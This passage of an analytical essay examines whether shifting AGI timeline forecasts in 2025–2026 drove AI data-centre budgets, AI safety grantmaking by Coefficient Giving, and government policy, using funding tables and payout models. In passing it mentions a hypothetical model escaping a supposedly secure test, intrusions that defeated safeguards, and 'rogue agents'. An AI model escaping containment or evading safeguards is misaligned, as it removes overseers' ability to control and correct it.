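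Published forecasts were also moving earlier during 2026, so there is no long period in which incidents occurred while forecasts stayed the same. But an incident can make action more urgent without changing when anyone expects advanced AI to arrive. Suppose officials expect that in eight years AI will be able to build its own successors, and believe that researchers need six years to learn how to control such AI, which leaves two years to spare. Then a model escapes from a test that its developer thought was secure, and the officials decide that learning to control it will take ten years. They are now two years short, although they still expect the AI to arrive in eight years.

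The institute concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Either faster progress or a series of failed safeguards would support that conclusion. Burnham's call for human control may therefore owe something to the July intrusions, even though Burnham talked mainly about self-improvement. To find out how much, a historian would need to compare the institute's earlier advice to ministers from before and after July, and see whether its estimate of AI progress or its estimate of oversight had changed.

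The American government had access to the same forecasts and knew about the same intrusions, yet it took a very different position. President Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails in September and has made winning the AI race against China a priority, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Forecasts could still have influenced American policy, because a leader who expects powerful AI soon might want either to restrain it or to build it before a rival does.

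## Did AI safety funding grow because forecasts moved or because AI made donors richer?

If revised AGI dates changed spending anywhere, AI safety is a likely place, because private donors can act on a forecast faster than governments can, and some of the field's main donors have long had forecasters to advise them. For example, Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 Bio Anchors report while working for the field's largest funder. But AI also created new fortunes in these years and drew many more researchers into safety work, and either change could have raised giving by itself.

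### How much donors gave

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants to wealthy donors, mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. The last three rows below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2023 figure comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of funders, and the other figures come from Coefficient Giving's annual reports.

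| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No separate figure | Grants for all catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022 |
| 2021 | About $400 million | All causes, including global health |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | All causes, including global health |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety grants in the public database |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field |
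| 2025 | $351 million | Same as 2024 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (on track) | Same as 2024 |

Only the last three rows are comparable, and they show a sixfold rise in two years. A list of funders compiled in 2026 gives $400 million for 2025 and a projected $1 billion for 2026. Most of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from a change of definition, so the more than twentyfold rise from $46 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2026 overstates the growth in funding.

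The figures for 2024 depend heavily on what is counted. The survey of funders counted $63.6 million in the public database. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put technical research alone at roughly $50 million in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave $46 million for the same category, which matches the 2023 total only by coincidence. The broadest figure, $168 million, is 2.6 times the database figure. If that ratio also held in 2023, the broad total for that year would be about $120 million, and growth from 2023 to 2026 would be about eightfold.

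The database also leaves out most grants from donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors provided about 15% of Coefficient's money in 2024. The list's $400 million for 2025 is the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, which may not match the categories Coefficient used for its own figure of $351 million.

All these figures are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money later. For example, Coefficient's 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

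*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that, on its narrow definition, the main funders gave $111.2 million in 2024, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy. The next largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024.

### Wealth, payout rate and the share for AI

A donor's giving to AI safety is the product of three factors:

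giving = wealth × share of wealth given each year × share of giving that goes to AI safety

The second factor is called the payout rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor's wealth doubles, the payout rate rises from 4% to 6%, and the share of giving that goes to AI safety rises from 10% to 20%.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by | Share of the growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
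| Wealth | $10 billion | $20 billion | 2 | 39% |
| Payout rate | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 23% |
| Share for AI safety | 10% | 20% | 2 | 39% |
| Giving to AI safety | $40 million | $240 million | 6 | 100% |

When the calculation uses logarithms, each factor's share of the growth doesn't depend on which factor changed first. These shares measure how much each factor changed but not why. Expecting AGI sooner can directly raise both the payout rate and the fraction of giving that goes to AI safety. If it caused the whole change in both, it would account for about 61% of the growth.

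Both factors can also rise for other reasons. Moskovitz and Tuna had long planned to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, which requires a rising payout rate whatever they think about AGI. AI safety's share of funding can even rise because donors get poorer. In March 2024, Coefficient Giving explained that many of its global health projects were about equally cost-effective and only just good enough to fund. When assets fell and it raised its standard, many of those projects no longer qualified. Catastrophic-risk projects varied much more in cost-effectiveness, so fewer were near the cut-off.

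Coefficient's published totals partly show how much of the real growth in its AI safety grants came from larger total giving and how much from a larger share for AI safety. According to Berger's 2026 letter, total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, so the 2024 total was about $670 million. AI safety therefore received about 25% of the total in 2024 and 35% in 2025. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, half of it to AI safety. Total giving would then have tripled since 2024, and AI safety's share would have doubled. On a log scale, the larger total would account for 62% of the growth in AI safety grants and the larger share for 38%.

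The $2 billion total is probably too low. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that money will go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If the other half went to AI safety, nothing would be left for biosecurity or farm animals. If the true total is $2.5 billion, growth in overall giving accounts for 74% of the growth in AI safety funding, and the larger share going to AI safety accounts for 26%.

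Most of the growth in AI safety grants coincided with a rise in giving to every major cause. Funding for GiveWell's charities through Coefficient rose from $87 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2026, although Coefficient calls this a one-off surge. Expecting AGI sooner is not an obvious reason to buy more malaria nets. Donors who think money will matter less after AGI might give sooner to every cause, but Coefficient says it is expanding across its causes because it expects many new donors and wants charities to be ready to use their money well.

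### Where the money came from

A loss of wealth does not always reduce AI safety funding straight away, as 2022 showed. Moskovitz held a lot of Meta stock, and Coefficient's available assets fell by roughly half that year. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Coefficient cut its planned grants to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. But it greatly expanded grants for AI safety and other long-term risks, because these had been limited more by a shortage of good projects than by money.

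Coefficient's total grants rose from about $400 million to over $650 million while assets halved, so the payout rate, measured against year-end assets, more than tripled. Before the stock market fell, Coefficient had planned to double its grants in 2022. A jump in the payout rate is therefore weak evidence that a donor now expects AGI sooner.

Most of the growth in 2025 also came from the Facebook fortune. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million through Coefficient that year, up from about $100 million in 2024, so Good Ventures provided about 70% of the $330 million increase in total giving.

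Wealth from AI companies could soon be much larger. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's valuation had risen from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to $350 billion. Fortune later reported that by June the valuation was $965 billion and the company had filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company will match their donations.

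The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued that stake at about $220 billion in May. TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.5% of the stake's value. The 2026 list of funders includes an estimate that around $250 million of this will go towards making society more resilient to AI, up from nothing in 2025. This is the clearest case of AI's commercial success paying for safety work, because almost all the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

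Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion to give away. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion. Berger told Smith that if both companies went public as planned, the total could be around $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He said nobody knew how much of it might come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. If even 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

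Most of that money had not arrived by September 2026, so it cannot have paid for much of the growth so far. But the prospect of it gave existing donors a reason to spend sooner. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years, and that a larger field will use the new donations better.

Timeline beliefs may have increased donors' wealth too. Some investors may value OpenAI and Anthropic highly because they expect AGI soon, and those valuations raise the amount that the companies' shareholders can give away. This could increase safety funding even if the donors don't share the investors' view. TNW warns that if AI shares crash, the budget for independent checks on AI companies would shrink too.

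### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 for reasons unrelated to AGI forecasts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had opened a charity, the Future Fund, that February. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety by August, equal to 70% of the AI safety funding that Open Philanthropy's database shows for all of 2023. Recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August.

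The loss of expected money was much larger. Coefficient had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, and the collapse cut its estimate of future funding for this work by more than half. Coefficient assumes that if a field's funding halves, an extra dollar does about twice as much good, because strong projects go without money. By that reasoning, the collapse gave it a reason to give more.

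Coefficient at first paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, until early 2023, though it also set up a programme for organisations that had lost FTX money. It then raised its standard for projects. A grant to buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for events about catastrophic risks, had seemed worthwhile when FTX was promising huge sums, but would not have met the new standard. Coefficient decided to roughly double its catastrophic-risk grants over the next few years, but they had hardly grown by the end of 2023.

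Funding therefore stalled in the year when published forecasts moved fastest. ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and AI researchers then brought their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years. Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants had grown by about 90% a year between 2019 and 2022, although the researchers' forecast date had moved by only one year since 2016.

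This is good evidence that revised forecasts did not quickly raise giving when donors had just lost money. It is weaker evidence about Coefficient's own beliefs, which may have changed differently from those in the surveys. Berger wrote that some colleagues had already thought breakthroughs like those of 2022 and 2023 were likely. Those colleagues had less reason than most people to revise their forecasts after ChatGPT.

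### Why an earlier date favours spending sooner

A donor who waits earns a return on investments but risks spending the money too late to help. Suppose investments grow by 7% a year and safety research is useful only before AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in the coming year is p, each dollar kept for a year becomes, on average, 1.07 × (1 − p) dollars of useful spending.

Under one view from the data-centre example, AGI has even odds of arriving within 30 years (p = 2.3%), and a donor who waits a year turns $1 into $1.05. Under the other, it has even odds of arriving within ten years (p = 6.7%), and waiting gains the donor nothing. With even odds within five years (p = 12.9%), the dollar becomes 93 cents.

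A donor would still not spend everything at once, because the best projects get funded first and additional money does less good. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes this effect in a model of a single donor with $4 billion, who spends on research and on influence over AI developers to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The table shows the best average payout rates for 2022 to 2030, depending on the year by which the donor thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

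| Difficulty of making AGI safe | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, so even a donor who expected AGI in 2050 had a reason to spend faster.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and recommends much lower spending rates. The donor should spend at most 3% a year if AGI has even odds of arriving by 2050, and 5% if it has even odds within a decade. The rates are probably lower mainly because money left over after AGI still has value in this model, which adds a reason to save. The recommended spending was much faster in an earlier version without that assumption.

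In both models, the best payout rate is higher when AGI is closer. Moving the AGI date from 2040 to 2030 multiplies the rate by 2.5 in Cook and Corlouer's medium case, and moving it from 2050 to within a decade multiplies it by about 1.7 in the simpler model. A donor who followed either model would not increase AI safety grants sixfold without other reasons, such as having more wealth or devoting a larger share of their giving to AI safety.

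Small revisions to a forecast should matter even less. Cook's (2022) follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two forecasts, one reaching even odds in 2027 and the other in 2039. Adjusting the spending plan brought almost no benefit if a donor's confidence in the earlier forecast changed by less than ten percentage points.

The payout rate can also rise when donors' timelines stay the same. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a donor should spend at a much higher rate if they have ten times as much money or can find more projects of similar quality. In a comment on the simpler model, one reader suggested that Open Philanthropy based its spending on whether it could find good projects, not on its timelines.

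Expecting AGI sooner can also change which projects donors choose. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AGI is near, while building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if AGI is further off. A donor who came to expect AGI sooner could move money from research in China to detailed planning without giving more in total.

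### What grantmakers wrote

Open Philanthropy did not need short timelines to start funding AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 the organization put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Berger told Smith that a low probability of a very large effect was enough to justify the work.

Grantmakers have since given several reasons for spending more, and only some are about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2024, Berger wrote that rapid progress had led him to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI", a belief about how much AI will change the world. In March 2025, he called it an open question whether shorter timelines meant Good Ventures should spend significantly faster. The answer depended partly on whether Coefficient could find enough good projects.

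Berger also thought that Coefficient had spent too slowly on technical research in 2024, mainly because it had trouble hiring senior staff and was disappointed with earlier research grants. Its technical research grants then more than tripled, to $157 million. In a 2026 letter, Berger explained that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, because researchers could study deception and other predicted problems in real systems. This effect of capability on funding doesn't require a change in the expected date of AGI.

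Timelines became more prominent in Coefficient's explanations in 2026. Berger wrote in the same letter that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that Coefficient's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that they were right. He admitted that extrapolating from recent progress is also how bubbles form. Late that summer, the head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for moving faster and the expected wave of new donors as the second.

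The grantmaking head attributed the shorter timelines to better AI systems, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth, and personal experience with the tools. For this person, then, AI's progress and sales affected the grants through timeline beliefs. According to the statement, most of Coefficient's work would be worth doing even if AGI were far off.

Tuna describes a similar change of mind in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In 2015, the time when AI risk would matter "seemed distant". Tuna came to feel the urgency as evidence of progress accumulated year after year, and because of trust in colleagues who knew the subject better. Tuna mentions no particular forecast.

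Coefficient's actions are better evidence than its explanations, which it also uses to recruit staff and donors. In 2025 it set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, which it would have little reason to do if it thought dates made no difference to its work. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and plan for a range of dates. Zabel's team is therefore evidence that timeline beliefs affected some of Coefficient's planning, but it doesn't show how much money those beliefs moved.

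Coefficient also sped up its decisions. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Donors who are merely richer have less reason to hurry than donors who expect AGI within a few years. But simpler approvals also let each employee handle more grants, which would be useful however far off AGI is.

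Timeline beliefs probably explain part of the increase in the share of Coefficient's money that goes to AI safety. They explain less of the rise in its total giving, which Coefficient attributes mainly to donors it expects. In March 2026, when its leaders were already considering shorter timelines, Berger warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient committed $352 million.

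### More people and projects after ChatGPT

A funder whose wealth and views about AGI stay the same will still give more if more good projects apply. In 2024, Coefficient estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had grown by around 50% a year for several years, though growth showed signs of slowing. At that rate, a funder that supported every project above a fixed standard would have given 2.25 times as much in 2026 as in 2024. On a log scale, that increase is 45% of a sixfold rise. The estimate covers pandemics as well as AI, and nobody knows whether the rate continued, so this shows only that the effect could be large.

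AI progress probably increased the number of safety projects seeking funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that this progress had significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. Some of them may have changed careers because they expected AGI sooner. If so, timeline beliefs raised funding by increasing the number of applicants, even if donors' own forecasts stayed the same.

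Earlier grants also increased the number of people who later applied for funding. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows, and by 2026 it was running several groups a year of around 100 people each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Part of the demand for money in 2026 therefore results from decisions made before ChatGPT and before most of the change in forecasts.

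Some evidence suggests that funding fell behind this growth. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in 2023, reports that Lightspeed Grants, a new fund, received 600 applications. The fund had about $5 million to give in its first round, or roughly $8,300 per application. Many of the applications may have been weak, and the collapse of FTX had left some organisations looking for new donors, so the ratio doesn't measure the shortage precisely.

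Coefficient said in 2025 that it could usually offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least cost-effective AI safety grants that Good Ventures was making. Coefficient was trying to attract those donors, but its claim is consistent with Berger's admission that technical funding had been too slow. Some of the added funding in 2025 and 2026 therefore probably went to projects that had already deserved support.

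The number of grantmakers has also limited how quickly funding can respond to projects, wealth or forecasts. Between 2019 and 2022, Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold while the staff responsible for them only doubled. In 2026, Coefficient still named staff time as the main obstacle to having more impact. Larger grants let the same staff commit more money, and Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. One of them, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and training in all of 2024.

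## Did spending and policy follow when forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026?

Timeline beliefs, capability and sales mostly moved together after 2020, but in 2025 many forecasters moved their AGI dates later while AI systems kept improving and revenue kept rising. If a belief in early AGI was driving spending and policy, the later dates should have slowed both, even though better products and higher sales would have encouraged them.

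Forecasts and sales also diverged in 2022 and 2023, when forecast dates became much earlier even though AI products had not yet earned much money. Early 2026 is less useful for separating their effects, because forecasts, capability and sales were all reasons to spend more.

Anyone can find a pattern that suits their favourite explanation after seeing the figures, so it helps to write down the predictions first.

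| Explanation | 2022–23: dates much earlier, few sales | 2025: dates later, sales rising | 2026: dates earlier, sales rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline beliefs, quick response | Sharp rise | Cuts or slower growth | Faster growth |
| Timeline beliefs, one-year delay | Rise in 2024 | Little change in pace | Fast growth early in the year, then slower |
| Capability gains | Rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Continued growth | Faster growth |
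| Commercial success | Little change | Growth in line with orders | Growth in line with orders |
| Hype | Rise with publicity | Slower growth once enthusiasm faded | Faster growth |

### How far the dates moved

In late 2024 OpenAI presented o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. The median date on Metaculus's harder AGI question was January 2032 on 22 December 2024 and April 2030 two months later. By January 2026 it had moved later, to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours (2026).

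The Metaculus forecast then moved earlier again. Copies of the question kept by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, show April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. The forecast was November 2030 on 26 July and April 2030 in December, the same as it had been in February 2025. The path between these dates is uncertain. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033 on 4 September, which is hard to reconcile with the July figure unless forecasters reversed direction twice in a few months.

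The time remaining until AGI matters more than the calendar date to someone deciding what to build. The Metaculus forecast for AGI was 5.1 years away in February 2025, 7.8 years in January 2026 and 3.3 years in December 2026.

80,000 Hours says forecasts moved later in 2025 mainly because reasoning models led to less than people had hoped. AI companies had trained these models on mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check the answer. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them more time to reason, and there were too few chips to repeat that increase in reasoning time.

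These were reasons to expect slower progress later, but they did not make existing products worse. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold in 2025, to $30 billion. A group of forecasters who were optimistic about AI had predicted $16 billion. 2025 is therefore unusually close to the comparison needed to support a causal claim, in which expected dates change but sales do not suffer. The comparison is still imperfect, because a director who heard that AI could not organise an event might have both pushed back the expected date of AGI and lowered next year's sales forecast.

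The shortening of timelines in 2026 is much harder to separate from capability gains. Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day in early February, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become hugely popular over the winter holidays. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast update made for similar reasons. On software tasks with easily checked results, AI could complete jobs about 20 times as long as METR's measurements suggested, rather than the four times the forecaster had expected. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the renewed excitement was self-reinforcing hype, and that AI may also have become useful enough for many workplaces to adopt it at once.

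### Changes of model, milestone and mind

Public forecasts can also move because forecasters change their method or their question. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought AGI had even odds of arriving. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. Two versions of it predicted a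 "superhuman coder" in 2027 and 2028, but Lifland's own date was 2030.

Several newspapers then misreported the change by comparing the year the group had thought *most likely* with a new median. AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the most likely year, so this comparison can show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. A finance director who learned of the new forecast from the press may have thought the change was larger than it was.

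The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, but the milestone kept changing:

- **April.** Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At this milestone an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **August.** Lifland and colleagues gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.
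- **November.** Lifland and colleagues switched to the superhuman AI researcher, which they now expect in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given this even odds before 2029.

In August the group also began to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Lifland and colleagues admit they had previously been unclear about this. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without intervention, and a 20% chance that governments will prevent that. The overall chance is then 40%. If the forecaster stops accounting for intervention, the published figure rises by ten percentage points even though their views haven't changed.

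Metaculus's median forecast moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025. Newcomers are unlikely to explain the shift, because the total number of forecasters rose only from 1,437 to 1,499. But the site gives recent predictions more weight, so a fairly small group of active users can move the median.

### Spending and policy, quarter by quarter

The next table lists these forecasts alongside decisions and statements from the same quarter. Meta and Alphabet tell investors how much capital spending they expect each year and revise the figure with their quarterly results. These figures reflect a change in plans sooner than actual spending does.

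| Quarter | Even-odds dates | Capital spending plans | Safety funding and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Metaculus April 2030; Kokotajlo moves from 2027 to 2028 | For 2025: Meta $60–65 billion, Alphabet $75 billion | Berger leaves open whether shorter timelines justify faster giving |
| Q2 2025 | Lifland 2031 | Meta $64–72 billion, Alphabet unchanged | California's expert panel urges preparation before any disaster |
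| Q3 2025 | Lifland 2033; Kokotajlo end of 2029 | Meta $66–72 billion, Alphabet $85 billion | EU duties for general-purpose models take effect; Newsom signs SB 53 |
| Q4 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030; Lifland 2035 | Meta $70–72 billion, Alphabet $91–93 billion | European Commission proposes delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses |
| Q1 2026 | Metaculus November 2033, then September 2032 | For 2026: Meta $115–135 billion, Alphabet $175–185 billion | Berger warns that AI grants might not rise dramatically |
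| Q2 2026 | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder date moves to mid 2028 | June forecasts: Meta $135 billion, Alphabet $180 billion | Starmer's speech starts from what is already known about AI |
| Q3 2026 | Metaculus November 2030; Kokotajlo's Automated Coder date November 2027 | Meta reports $31.1 billion for the second quarter alone | Coefficient commits $352 million in August; Burnham puts AI at the top of the G20 agenda |
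| Q4 2026 | Metaculus April 2030; AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 | Meta $135–145 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion | Burnham calls for an agreement on human control |

The companies announced their biggest spending increases when forecasts for the arrival of AGI were near their furthest dates. In January and February 2026, Meta and Alphabet gave ranges for their 2026 spending. The midpoint of Meta's range was 74% above its 2025 spending, and the midpoint of Alphabet's was almost double its 2025 spending. The Metaculus forecast for AGI had just reached November 2033.

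January budgets cover a new year, so they tend to rise more than later revisions do. A fairer comparison uses only the revisions made within each year. Measured from the middle of each range, Meta raised its plan by 14% during 2025 and Alphabet by 23%. During 2026, when forecasts moved earlier, the increases were 12% and 11%. In dollars, the 2026 increases were larger, at about $15 billion for Meta and $20 billion for Alphabet, compared with $8.5 billion and $17 billion in 2025. Neither measure shows the companies holding back in 2025, so the version of the timeline explanation in which spending responds quickly to forecasts fails for these two companies. So does a version of the hype explanation in which budgets closely follow the mood.

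Spending could also have influenced forecasts in early 2026, since the new budgets came before the AI Futures Project's April forecast. In August, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, noted that the model's inputs dated from December and that they now expected higher AI capital spending. Short timelines and large budgets may therefore have later agreed partly because forecasters were responding to the budgets.

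AI safety funding fits timeline beliefs slightly better. Coefficient's grants roughly doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026, so they grew faster when forecasts moved earlier. But they also grew rapidly in 2025, when forecasts moved later, and the prospect of many new donors could also explain the faster growth in 2026. Two annual growth rates are not enough to separate these causes. Monthly data might not help either, because a few grants above $20 million can dominate a month's total.

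Policy did not consistently follow forecasts. The Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after forecasts had lengthened, as we would expect if timeline beliefs drove policy, but its stated reason was that technical standards were not ready. Newsom signed SB 53 while forecasts were lengthening, whereas Burnham acted after they had shortened. With so few decisions, each with its own local causes, it is possible to find examples that fit any theory.

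### The 2022 to 2023 gap

The earlier gap between forecasts and spending looks like even stronger evidence against the idea that dates matter. The expected date on the easier Metaculus question moved 16 years earlier in about a year, The Decoder reported in July 2023, and AI researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Yet the five largest builders of data centres spent $150 billion in 2023, slightly less than in 2022.

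But within the flat total, spending shifted towards AI. Amazon was cutting back after building too many warehouses during the pandemic, and the other four companies' combined spending rose by about 7%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled, from $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next. Nvidia had many other customers, but cloud companies were among the largest, and they were evidently buying far more AI chips while spending less on other things.

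The flat total in 2023 is as hard to explain by capability gains as by timeline beliefs, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already impressing people that year. Both explanations work only if there was a delay before the 51% rise in 2024. Commercial success explains the delay more easily, because AI products had not yet brought in much revenue, but companies bought chips before that revenue arrived.

Some people's forecasts changed little. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved only from 2029 to 2027 during 2022. An executive who already expected AGI within a decade would have had far less reason to revise a budget than one who shared the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

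### Could dates have mattered anyway?

What happened in 2025 does not rule out an effect of AGI dates on budgets, partly because data centres take a long time to plan and build. A company that committed to one in February 2025, when Metaculus expected AGI in 2030, might still have been paying for it a year later, when the forecast had moved to 2033. Companies that review their long-term plans once a year could have missed most of the change in forecasts.

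A one-year delay between forecasts and spending would fit the rise in 2024 and the large budgets of early 2026. With such a delay, plans made around the end of 2026 should also show slower growth. The June estimate of the five companies' 2027 spending is $1.09 trillion, about 37% above their October plans for 2026, when their spending more than doubled. That looks like the expected slowdown, but companies that have used up most of their free cash flow would slow down anyway.

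Researchers should use the dates of orders to set the delay between forecast changes and spending changes in advance, because if they choose it after seeing the data, they can make almost any explanation fit. Companies' accounts would help because they list purchase commitments. Board papers would be better because they would show when directors made each decision and what they expected at the time.

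A small change in the forecast date may also leave a plan unchanged. In the earlier example, a data centre is worth building if the chance of AGI during its life exceeds 10%. Suppose its equipment lasts six years and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. For a company deciding in 2025, even odds by 2028 imply a 75% chance of AGI within those six years, and even odds by 2031 imply 50%, so it builds in both cases. The even-odds date would have to be about 40 years away for the chance to fall to 10%. If the project needed a 60% chance instead, the same three-year shift in the forecast would lead the company to cancel it.

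By early 2026, even prominent sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun expected AI that could replicate a human worker in about ten years, according to 80,000 Hours. A plan that made sense on that timeline would still have made sense after every forecast revision of 2025. Spending and policy may therefore not have responded to those revisions, even if they did respond to the much larger change in forecasts since 2020.

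For anyone preparing for a small chance of very early AGI, medians can also exaggerate the differences between forecasts. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had median dates for the Automated Coder that were spread over more than two years, but the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving all fell between January and June 2027.

Safety researchers disagree about how useful a more precise date is. In the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one participant defended timeline models as useful for their community's strategy. Spending and policy may not have responded in 2025 because forecasts didn't cross a date that would have changed decision-makers' plans. To test this, researchers could ask executives, officials and grantmakers which forecast date would make them change a particular plan, then check what they do when forecasts cross it.

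The people who approve budgets may also have ignored the public forecasters. In September 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland had already moved their dates later, Zuckerberg was still worried that superintelligence might be possible in three years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise explains why an outside forecaster doubted Anthropic's prediction about its own field. If company leaders did not change their expectations in 2025, their budgets could not have responded to such a change. Quarterly private surveys of directors, unlike more data from Metaculus, would settle this.

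Revenue poses the hardest problem because it rose throughout, so higher sales could have hidden a real effect of later AGI dates. The investment model used earlier gives an idea of how large that effect could be. If AGI is again treated as a 22-fold jump in output, moving its median forecast date from 5.1 to 7.8 years away, as happened on Metaculus in 2025, lowers the amount of capital that companies want by about 22%. If orders alone would have doubled that amount, it would still have risen by 56%. Outsiders would have seen rapid growth and no sign that timelines mattered, even though the later date had reduced the capital companies wanted.

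The forecasters' own records show how far sales and progress towards AGI can diverge. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. According to a passage quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts, their scoring put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up of AI research at only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. An executive could therefore have become less confident about early AGI and more confident about sales at the same time.

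Comparing companies offers a way around this problem, because sales gave some of them more reason to build than others. Meta had no cloud orders in 2025, so the shift to later AGI forecasts should have restrained its spending more than Alphabet's. Meta's spending revisions that year were about nine percentage points smaller than Alphabet's, and the gap disappeared in 2026, when forecasts moved earlier. Timeline beliefs would produce this pattern, but with two companies it could easily be chance, and Google Cloud's growth alone could explain the 2025 difference. A convincing comparison would need many companies, with data on the share of each one's capacity already sold to customers and on its directors' own AGI forecasts.
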